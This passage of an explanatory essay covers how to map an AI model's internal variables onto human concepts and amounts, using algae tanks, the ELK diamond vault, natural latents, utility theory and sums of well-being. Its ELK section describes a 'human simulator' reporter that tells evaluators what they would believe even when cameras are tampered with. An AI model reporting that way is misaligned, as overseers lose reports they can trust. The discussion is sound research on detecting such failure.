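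Requiring equal scoops to have equal values still leaves two reasonable answers. The new levels could be worth 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 if the tank is the same size and the scoops are smaller than the old model implied. They could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 if the scoops are the same size and the tank is bigger. We would need to weigh a scoop or measure the tank to decide. De Blanc notices a similar ambiguity in the corridor, where the old goal could also, less plausibly, mean standing one step from the right end.

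The method's strength is that it needs no labels for the states, only actions and sensors that both models share. De Blanc calls it ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous quantities such as mass, though requiring that sums be preserved would be a natural addition.

### Asking the model instead

Another approach trains a model to answer questions in human terms. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the cameras will show if the AI carries out a plan, and people choose plans whose predicted videos look good. If a plan lets a thief tamper with the cameras, the predicted video may look fine even though the network's internal variables reflect the tampering. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, which uses those variables to answer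 questions such as whether the diamond is still there. ARC, which published the report, says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The intended reporter is a direct translator, which computes each human concept from the network's variables. For instance, it could locate the diamond by checking what the network represents at every position in space. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers whenever the person is right, so both fit correct training labels equally well.

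Checking whether the reporter's masses sum correctly would not expose a human simulator. Suppose the cameras show 3 kilograms of diamond in one vault and 2 in another, but a thief has emptied the first vault and left a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The simulator would still report 3 kilograms, 2 kilograms and a total of 5, because people add masses too. Christiano and colleagues consider more general checks for consistency across situations, but suspect that some cheating strategy always exists.

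The researchers also consider penalising complicated reporters. This could favour a direct translator, which has to specify only how to compute the human concepts, over a human simulator, which has to reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning. But if the network's model becomes large and unfamiliar enough, translating it may become more complicated than simulating a person. Totals may be among the easier concepts to translate, since a reporter can apply one short formula at every position and sum the results. This shortens the reporter's description but doesn't reduce its computing time, which the researchers also consider penalising.

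*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later proved a theorem about training that uses only a model's behaviour and does not favour one model over another when they perform equally well. Even if all the feedback is correct, such training may produce a model that imitates the evaluator, provided the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that performs optimally will imitate it.

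The theorem doesn't address rebinding because it assumes that the human and the AI use the same variables. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the model. Their result doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal variables. For example, an investigator could prefer a reporter whose reading for mass depends on a latent variable that has already passed tests of joining and intervention.

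Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside borderline cases. They want correct answers to questions that people already understand and that someone who knew what had happened could answer clearly. They count an estimate of a quantity as a failure only if its error is large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity and the ambiguity in its definition. Reporting 3 kilograms in an empty vault would clearly be a failure, but a model could report a deuteron's mass as the sum of the masses of its proton and neutron without failing if the question didn't specify which kind of mass it meant.

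They argue that this may be enough for safety, because people who remain safe can settle the harder questions later. The argument is convincing for a machine that guards an existing diamond but weaker for one that maximises an amount, since a small ambiguity can determine which plan scores highest. If fused and unfused matter differ by 0.7 percent under one definition and not at all under another, the maximiser's choice may depend entirely on which definition it uses.

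### Variables that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist, whatever the other model looks like. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Each agent's latent must account for everything the observations have in common, so that once we know the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.

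Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if it satisfies one more condition, that we can work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The condition is sufficient because any information that appears in both observations must also be in Bob's latent. It is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's would then have to be a function of that observation.

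Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any region with enough molecules reveals the temperature, and distant regions have almost nothing else in common.

A total usually isn't a natural latent over the parts it sums. If two people fill two tanks independently, for example, the mass in one tank doesn't determine the total. A total may still be a natural latent over time. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one component of the state is conserved while the rest becomes thoroughly scrambled. Either the early or the late state then determines the conserved component, and the two states share little other information. The energy of an isolated gas is such a component.

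The theorem doesn't determine the variable's scale. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same observations, each latent is a function of the other, but the function needn't preserve order. Energies of 1, 2 and 3 in Alice's model could be 7, 2 and 5 in Bob's. To recover amounts, an investigator would have to let the systems exchange energy and find the rescaling that keeps the sum constant, as with the two pendulums.

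Some variables can be worked out from either observation but aren't natural latents, because they don't account for everything the observations have in common. Any latent that does account for everything still determines them. This translation works in only one direction and can lose information about amounts. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a biased coin in two sets of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each set. The two results usually agree. The coin's bias accounts for everything the two sets have in common, and it determines the result to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. The result shows which side the coin favours but not how strongly.

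Observations would reveal most physical amounts only noisily, and later work covers latents of this kind. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) stated that if a noisy natural latent exists, some exact function of the observations does nearly as well. The original proof had a flaw. In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a new proof for two observations, which the Lean theorem prover checked. It shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and further proofs have reduced this bound to 96. Even with a factor of 96, an error of 0.01 bits could become almost a full bit, so the guarantee is useful only when the noisy latent is already very accurate.

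### How much of rebinding is a question of value?

All these methods look for a correspondence between models, but sometimes the right one depends on people's values. Arbital compares carbon-14 with the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees. A chimpanzee has many of the mental abilities of a typical person, but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. We could know all the relevant facts about its brain and still disagree about whether our concern for people should extend to it. Any rule that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would decide this, perhaps without anyone noticing.

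Whether a deuteron has less rest mass than its parts and whether a latent variable tracks rest mass or energy are questions of fact, but whether a goal should follow rest mass or energy is a question of value. Arbital suggests separating these parts of the problem, for example by first asking how to redefine carbon in a world where carbon-12 is the only isotope. The machine could then ask its programmers about borderline cases. But if its definition of "programmer" also uses the old concepts, that definition must be rebound to the new ones too.

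A commenter on the article objects that this difficulty arises only if someone writes the goal in terms of one model. If a machine instead learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions, it could relearn the meaning the same way after its model of physics changed. This is a good reason to specify goals through examples and questions rather than a fixed list of parts. The approach works less well for carbon-14, because examples collected before the discovery of neutrons don't show whether to count it.

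## Stating goals about amounts in a model's variables

Once someone has found a variable that refers to the right thing, they still have to state the goal in terms of its values. A ranking is enough for some goals, but others will be scored wrongly unless the values add or average as the amounts do.

Suppose a machine that manages the algae tanks described earlier has two options. Option A yields 4 kilograms of algae for certain. Option B yields either 1 or 9 kilograms, with equal probability. The model's latent variable is the base-2 logarithm of mass in kilograms, so its values for 1, 4 and 9 kilograms are 0, 2 and 3.17.

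### Which goals survive a rescaling

If the outcomes are certain, "more is better" ranks them the same way after any strictly increasing rescaling, because 9 kilograms ranks above 4, and 4 above 1, on either scale. "At least 2 kilograms" also keeps its meaning if someone translates the threshold into a reading of 1. To do that, they need only the model's reading for a tank known to hold 2 kilograms, not a formula. A machine that applied the number 2 directly to the readings would have to produce 4 kilograms. *Ethics without numbers* (Jacob Nebel, 2023) makes the same point about a collector who wants only rocks above a certain level on the Mohs scale of hardness, and who is still treating that scale as only a ranking.

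Some goals need only the order of the amounts, even under uncertainty. Option A has the better worst case on both scales. It is also certain to yield at least 2 kilograms, while option B has a 50 percent chance, and rescaling doesn't change these probabilities.

Option B has the higher expected amount, 5 kilograms against 4, but its average reading is 1.58, against 2 for option A. A machine that maximised the average reading would therefore choose A. It would treat B as equal to 3 kilograms for certain, since the base-2 logarithm of 3 is also 1.58. If the readings were square roots instead, both options would average 2, so the machine would be indifferent. The order of the three amounts is therefore compatible with preferring A, preferring B or being indifferent.

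The same numbers can describe amounts in two places. Suppose option A puts 4 kilograms in each of two tanks, and option B puts 1 kilogram in one and 9 in the other. Option B has more total mass, 10 kilograms to 8, but adding the readings ranks option A higher.

| Goal | Option A, in kilograms | Option B, in kilograms | Option A, in readings | Option B, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
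| Highest chance of at least 2 kilograms | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Highest expected amount | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Highest total in two tanks | 8 | 10 | 4 | 3.17 |
| Share of the total in the fuller tank | 50% | 90% | 50% | 100% |

To see which rescalings f preserve every comparison of expected amounts, note that an even chance of x or y has the same expected amount as (x + y)/2 for certain. So f has to satisfy

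f((x + y)/2) = (f(x) + f(y))/2.

The only continuous, strictly increasing functions that do so have the form f(x) = ax + b with a > 0, which are the permissible transformations of an interval scale. An interval scale is also enough for comparing totals across the same number of tanks. If the number of tanks differs, the scale's zero matters too. One tank of 4 kilograms holds more than three tanks of 1 kilogram each, but adding 5 to every reading gives totals of 9 and 18, which reverses the order.

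If the investigator knows the rescaling, they can solve this by converting each reading to a mass before adding or averaging. Converting afterwards doesn't work. Option B's average reading of 1.58 converts to 3 kilograms, not 5.

### Exchange rates between quantities

Changing the unit doesn't reverse either ranking. In grams, the expected amounts are 4,000 and 5,000. The logarithmic readings all rise by the same constant, so option A still has the higher average reading.

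Units matter more when a goal combines two quantities. Suppose option A uses 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity and option B uses 3, and the owner would give up 1 kilogram of algae to save 1 kilowatt-hour. Subtracting 1 kilogram per kilowatt-hour from the expected amounts of 4 and 5 kilograms gives scores of 3 for A and 2 for B, so the machine chooses A. If an engineer switches to grams but still subtracts 1 per kilowatt-hour, the scores become 3,999 and 4,997, and the machine chooses B. The engineer should also have changed the exchange rate to 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour.

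Nebel compares such constants to the gravitational constant, which also has units. Without such a constant, a sum of two different quantities has no meaning. Nebel's example is ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and height in inches.

A model's variables may have unfamiliar units, so the exchange rate between two variables has to account for the units of both. If the algae variable rises by 0.4 per kilogram and the energy variable by 2 per kilowatt-hour, a rate of 1 kilogram per kilowatt-hour becomes 0.4/2 = 0.2. The scores are then 1.2 and 0.8, in the same ratio as before. The rate has to be converted again whenever a new model replaces the variables, as in the diamond maximizer's problem. A goal that multiplies two quantities, such as kilograms of algae times hours of storage, needs no exchange rate, because changing either unit multiplies every score by the same number.

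### Utility is on a scale of its own

A farmer might prefer option A even after learning that option B has the higher expected amount. This could be reasonable, because 1 kilogram might be too little to keep the farm in business. Economists represent such preferences with a number called utility.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to construct utility from choices between gambles. Their theorem assumes that a person can rank all gambles consistently. It also assumes that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them. This resembles monotonicity, the rule about adding the same object to both pans. A further condition, similar to the Archimedean axiom, excludes outcomes so good or bad that no change in the odds could compensate for them. A person who meets these conditions ranks gambles by their expected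 utility.

For the farmer, we can give 1 kilogram a utility of 0 and 9 kilograms a utility of 1. We then look for a probability p such that 4 kilograms for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of 9 kilograms and a chance 1 − p of 1 kilogram. Any utility function U that represents the farmer's choices must satisfy U(4) = pU(9) + (1 − p)U(1), so

p = (U(4) − U(1)) / (U(9) − U(1)).

The farmer's choices fix this ratio of differences but leave the zero and the unit open, which puts utility on an interval scale.

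They don't require utility to be linear in the amount. If it is linear, p is 3/8 and the farmer prefers option B, which offers 9 kilograms with a probability of 1/2. If utility is logarithmic, p is about 0.63 and the farmer prefers option A. In that case, the model's readings would happen to be a correct utility function. But the readings may be logarithmic because of how the algae grew in the training data, while the farmer's utility depends on attitudes to risk, so we can't expect the two to match.

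The encyclopedia article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* stresses that this kind of utility is cardinal (its differences are meaningful) only for lotteries. With logarithmic utility, going from 1 to 4 kilograms raises utility by 0.63 and going from 4 to 9 raises it by 0.37. These figures predict which gambles the farmer will accept, but they don't show that the first increase brings nearly twice as much satisfaction as the second.

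### What preference data can repair

If the algae model's readings rise with mass but nobody knows the function, asking the farmer to choose between guaranteed amounts only confirms their order. Asking about gambles provides more information, because the farmer's answers determine a utility for each reading, such as 0 for a reading of 0, 0.63 for a reading of 2 and 1 for a reading of 3.17. With enough answers, a machine could maximise the farmer's expected utility without anyone knowing the masses in kilograms.

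These utilities still don't determine how much two tanks hold in total. The farmer would also have to compare combinations, for example by judging whether the algae from two small tanks is as good as that from a larger one. If the farmer cares only about the total amount, these judgments will match the results of a pan balance, and they can be used to construct an additive scale without any gambles. But in that case, using a balance would be cheaper and more accurate than asking the farmer.

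Preference data can't restore information that the readings don't contain. If the same reading corresponds to different masses in bright and dim light, no single utility assigned to that reading can be right. Preferences also don't improve a model's predictions. If the model can predict only which of two plans will yield more algae, it doesn't provide the possible amounts and probabilities needed to calculate expected utility.

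Developers of language models face a related problem when they train on people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always select the most preferred model from those available. Suppose one model gives slightly better medical answers and another gives much better legal answers. The comparisons show which model is better on each subject but not by how much, so they don't determine which model is better overall.

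More comparisons of the same kind don't help. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) considers an algorithm with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For the algae, even unlimited comparisons of guaranteed amounts would establish only that 9 is better than 4 and 4 is better than 1. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* therefore proposes collecting cardinal feedback, which records how much better an answer is. Another option is to keep using comparisons but include gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. If people chose between a guaranteed improvement in medical answers and a gamble on better legal ones, we could infer from their choices how they weigh one improvement against the other.

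### Is there a sum of well-being?

Many people would want a powerful machine to promote well-being. Classical utilitarianism holds that we should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being, which assumes that such a sum exists. Derek Parfit compared this sum to the mass of milk in a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop. Nebel (2023) asks in *The Sum of Well-Being* whether this comparison is justified, since well-being might be more like hardness. On the Mohs scale, diamond's number (10) is the sum of topaz's (8) and gypsum's (2), but diamond's hardness isn't in any sense the sum of theirs.

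An interval scale of well-being would let us add gains and losses. If Cat gains twice as much as Ann, and Ann gains as much as Bob, Cat's gain equals the other two combined. If every outcome has the same people, we can then find the outcome with the greatest total gain relative to the others. If the number of people varies, we also need to know which lives have zero well-being, just as we needed a true zero for the tanks.

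Philosophers have proposed several zero levels for well-being, including the value of never existing and the value of a life that never gets better or worse. Nebel objects that choosing a zero level isn't enough to make well-being additive. The Celsius scale assigns zero to the freezing point of water, but two systems at 2 degrees don't have a combined temperature of 4 degrees. A joining operation that satisfied the extensive axioms would supply a genuine zero, because a life with no well-being would leave the value of anything it joined unchanged.

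### Joining parts of lives, whole lives or propositions

Nebel first considers defining the sum of two people's well-being by joining parts of a life. Your well-being plus mine would be the value of a life that starts with a part as good as your whole life and continues with a part as good as mine. Monotonicity then requires that the order of the parts not matter. But many people think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if their parts are equally good. Years of work towards becoming an astronaut may also be worth more if the person later succeeds.

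Another problem with the Archimedean axiom is that it implies that enough barely worthwhile moments, lived one after another, would be better than any wonderful life, however long. Dropping the axiom doesn't fully solve this. If we divide the wonderful life into equally good parts, each lasting perhaps a second, monotonicity still implies that each part is better than any number of barely worthwhile moments.

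We could instead join whole lives by putting them in one population. The result depends on what we compare:

- If we compare how good the populations are, the axioms imply that a population's goodness is the sum of the goodness of its lives. Egalitarians reject this, because adding the same people to two populations can create inequality in one and reverse their order.
- If we compare how much well-being the populations contain, we come close to assuming the sum we wanted to explain.
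- If we compare how good the lives are for the people who live them, the axioms fail. When everyone in one population is better off than everyone in another, the first seems better for its members however many people the second contains.

Another way to join lives is in sequence, as if one person lived them all without remembering the earlier ones. This avoids assuming that well-being adds up within a life. But it may be impossible for one person to live several lives, especially if personal identity depends on memory. Joining lives this way also implies that if your life is good, living it twice is better than living it once, and living it a thousand times is better still. Someone could reasonably enjoy their life without wanting to repeat it.

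Nebel's last proposal joins propositions, such as "Ann has a happy childhood", some of which are good or bad for a person in the most basic way. A life with a happy childhood and then a sad adulthood may be worse than those two facts alone would make it, because it declines. This proposal counts the decline as a third basic fact. It then replaces all three with equally good or bad facts that don't interact, so joining them creates no further value.

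This proposal is the most flexible because it allows the shape of a life to matter. But it can add the well-being of many people only if there is always one possible person for whom equally good facts could all hold without interacting. Such facts may not exist if the most important goods are relations between the parts of a life.

Nebel leaves open whether well-being can be summed. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters, regardless of when it occurs, can accept the first proposal quite easily. A goal that refers to total well-being therefore depends on a theory of what makes lives good.

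### What follows if well-being does add

The economist Kenneth Arrow once said he would like to be a utilitarian, but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" He had proved in 1951 that rankings alone are a poor basis for social choice, because if a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a social ranking and meets a few reasonable conditions, one person's preferences must dictate the result.

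*Extensive measurement in social choice* (Nebel, 2024) examines what changes if each person's well-being has an additive scale. If we can't compare one person's unit with another's, the social ranking must stay the same when we rescale each person's numbers separately. We might also require that the ranking not depend on who has which level of well-being, and that an outcome rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

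These requirements conflict. Let the pair (2, 0) stand for an outcome that gives Ann 2 units and Bob none. Since it doesn't matter who has which level, (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2), which is better than (0, 1). So (2, 0) is better than (0, 1). If we halve Ann's numbers and double Bob's, this becomes the claim that (1, 0) is better than (0, 2). But (0, 2) is as good as (2, 0), which is better than (1, 0). An additive scale for each person is therefore not enough, and we also need an exchange rate between people.

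Multiplying people's well-being numbers would avoid the need for an exchange rate, as it did for algae and hours, but it only works if everyone's well-being is positive. Nebel proves that if the social ranking must also satisfy the extensive axioms, only a dictatorship is left. A ranking that satisfies those axioms has to follow a weighted sum, and if more than one person had a positive weight, changing each person's unit separately could reverse the ranking.

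By contrast, if well-being can be compared between people, classical utilitarianism is the only rule left under similar conditions, even when populations vary in size. The proof assumes that both individual well-being and the social ranking satisfy the extensive axioms. Egalitarians can reject the assumption about the social ranking for the reason given earlier, and Nebel regards both assumptions as open questions.

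### Ethics without numbers

Economists often require a social ranking to stay the same if everyone's well-being numbers double, because the doubling could be just a change of unit. Amartya Sen noticed that the same doubling could also mean that everyone is really better off. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate the difference with two people whose levels are 40 and 70 in one outcome and 50 each in another. If everyone's well-being falls by half, the levels become 20 and 35 in the first outcome and 25 each in the second. If the unit is also halved, the numbers return to their original values even though everyone is worse off.

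A reasonable rule might rank outcomes by their total at the original levels but give priority to the worst-off person once anyone falls below some threshold. It would choose the first outcome before the fall and the second after it. A rule based only on the numbers can't do this, because the numbers are the same in both cases. Morreau and Weymark therefore include the scale on which the numbers were measured as another input to the rule.

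In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel states ethical views without numbers, using levels of well-being and the relations between them. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by joining everyone's levels. As with weights, multiplication could represent joining just as well as addition, so utilitarianism isn't essentially a view about adding.

This approach also allows a rule to refer to a particular level of well-being. With only a ranking of levels, we could maximise the number of people above some level, much as the algae goal used a threshold. With an additive scale, we could give priority to the worse off by maximising

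−e^(−v₁/λ) − e^(−v₂/λ) − …,

where v₁, v₂ and so on are people's levels of well-being and λ is a fixed positive level.

Suppose λ is 1. For two people, well-being levels of 1 and 1 score −0.736, slightly better than −0.742 for levels of 0.5 and 2. If everyone's well-being halves, the scores become −1.213 and −1.147, so the ranking reverses. If only the unit of measurement changes, λ changes with it and the scores stay the same.

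It is unclear how anyone could discover the correct value of λ. If we know levels of well-being only by comparing them, we might be unable to tell whether everyone's level is half of what we thought. Nebel accepts that this makes rules with such constants less attractive but sees no reason to assume that we can always know which outcome is better. That may be reasonable in ethics, but someone who writes such a goal for a machine still has to choose a value for λ.

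The approach also helps when well-being is measured only on an interval scale. If the ranking must stay the same whenever the unit or zero changes, then under modest assumptions adding a person improves the world exactly when that person is better off than average. Adding terrible lives to a population whose lives are even worse would then be an improvement. A rule can avoid this by measuring everyone's well-being from a fixed level, but someone has to choose that level.

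### Sums without a joining operation

Some philosophers think we already understand what it means to add well-being. Krister Bykvist defends an operation that joins levels of well-being directly, much as we add two masses without putting any objects on a scale. Nebel has no intuitive grasp of such an operation. Bykvist links it to ways of combining the things that have value, but Nebel replies that we would still need to know that those ways exist.

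Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that separate people have independent value, so torturing five people to death is five times worse than torturing one to death, all else being equal. This is plausible, and it avoids treating the victims as one person with one long life. But it gives a scale only for copies of the same harm, like a set of equal weights. To add unequal harms, we would also need to know how many milder harms are as bad as one death by torture. Some people think no number of headaches would be as bad, and if they are right, these harms violate the Archimedean axiom.

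The economist John Harsanyi derived a sum from other assumptions in 1955. In Harsanyi's theorem, each person's preferences and the social ranking satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and if everyone is indifferent between two options, society is too. Let W be the social utility of an outcome that gives two people utilities u₁ and u₂. Because of the indifference condition, W depends only on these two numbers. In any gamble, both people's utilities and W are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by the same probabilities. If the outcomes are varied enough, W must therefore have the form

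W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b.

The weights a₁ and a₂ are exchange rates between the two people. If we double the numbers for one person's utility, we have to halve that person's weight. Harsanyi's conditions don't determine the weights, so a utilitarian has to compare the two people's utilities in some other way.

Sen and John Weymark raised a more serious objection, which is that the theorem adds utilities, not well-being. Using the algae numbers again, suppose option A gives two people 4 units of well-being each, option B gives them 1 and 9, and each person's utility is the base-2 logarithm of their well-being. With equal weights, option A has the higher sum of utilities (4 against 3.17), but option B has more total well-being (10 against 8). Both rankings satisfy Harsanyi's indifference condition in this comparison, but maximising expected total well-being would conflict with these people's own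 choices between gambles.

John Broome has tried to close this gap by arguing that total utility measures the total of people's good. A simpler reply defines amounts of well-being by the gambles a prudent person would accept. The two sums then agree by definition, but the 1, 4 and 9 units in the example would no longer be amounts of well-being. Alternatively, a follower of Harsanyi could give up the claim about total well-being. Nebel agrees that if we already know the right utilities and weights, it makes no practical difference whether the weighted sum measures anything.

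Harsanyi's original theorem also compares only outcomes with the same people. Since the utilities have no fixed zero, they don't determine whether adding a third person would raise or lower the total.
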